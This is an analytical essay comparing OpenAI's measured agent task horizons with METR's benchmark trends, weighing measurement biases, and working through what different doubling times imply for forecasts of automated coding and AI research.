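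Errors by OpenAI's classifier can make the measured horizon too short or too long. If the classifier labels good work as failure, it lowers the ceiling, as impossible requests do. If it accepts flawed work, the true horizon is shorter than 16 minutes. Errors in its estimates of human time also put tasks of different lengths in the same band. Some jobs that it rates at ten minutes take an hour, so agents fail them more often and the 80% point moves towards shorter tasks.

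Researchers also change what they delegate. They probably give agents harder tasks until the agents start to struggle, as a manager does with a capable assistant. The success rate at a given task length could then stay flat while the agents improved. OpenAI has warned of the opposite effect, which would exaggerate progress, Infobae reports. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

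Insiders' speed and unclear requests could plausibly explain much of the gap in level. That would make the ECI conversion a poor guide to what an employer can expect this month, but the gap would have to grow to show that agents are improving slowly.

### Delay or divergence

A constant gap only delays a trend. If company horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, a 33-fold gap would put them 18 months behind, and a hundredfold gap only two years. Todd makes this argument about METR's messier tasks, on which agents did worse but improved at a similar rate. Naam accepts the arithmetic, noting that a factor of 100 is only seven doublings, but argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

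OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Fitting the same kind of curve to the March rates gives horizons to compare with October's:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has hardly changed. The 50% horizon has grown much faster. Over the seven months, its gap with METR's trend widened by a factor of about 1.5, while the gap at 80% roughly tripled.

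This pattern would appear if a fixed share of requests were impossible to satisfy. Better agents would complete more of the hard but possible jobs, which would lift the 50% horizon, but they would still fail on requests that make no sense. The slow growth at 80% is therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than it first appears. The slower growth at 50% is harder to dismiss, though it is based on two months of data from one company.

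The difference shifts forecasts by years. For OpenAI's agents to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 40 hours, their time horizon would have to double 7.2 times from 16 minutes. They would reach that level around the end of 2028 at METR's doubling time, around the end of 2030 at seven months per doubling, and in about 2038 at 19 months. A widening gap would mean that benchmark trends overstate the speed of progress at work as well as its current level, and that the error grows with each further year of extrapolation.

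Naam's chart soon entered the wider argument about whether AI will transform the economy quickly. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used it to answer a critic who had cited the METR and ECI trends as evidence of very short timelines. Hanania prefers market indicators, but those don't all favour the sceptics. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were slightly too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion that December, and it reached $30.5 billion. (She suspects that the forecasting survey gave her too low a starting figure, which would explain some of the miss.)

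### A scenario both late and early

Progress on task length is behind the schedule in AI 2027, but the blogger Zvi thinks the speed of AI research is several months ahead of it. He bases this on METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Zvi reports that Greenblatt, whose fast case for 2025 had proved too high, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra thinks the finding points to much shorter timelines than the AI 2027 team has projected. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers' labour to be perhaps ten times as productive.

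Agents that are reliable only on 16-minute jobs could still speed up a company that much, because a researcher can run several on two-hour jobs and keep the half that work, as long as checking is quick. The speedup at Anthropic also comes mainly from AI assistance, which a horizon for unaided work doesn't measure. The 1.9 figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, so it may share the bias that Naam describes.

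The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was METR's switch to a revised set of test tasks.

In an extrapolation quoted by Zvi, Todd projects from Anthropic's automation records that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. If OpenAI's 50% horizon continued to grow at its March-to-October rate, it would reach only about seven hours by mid-2027.
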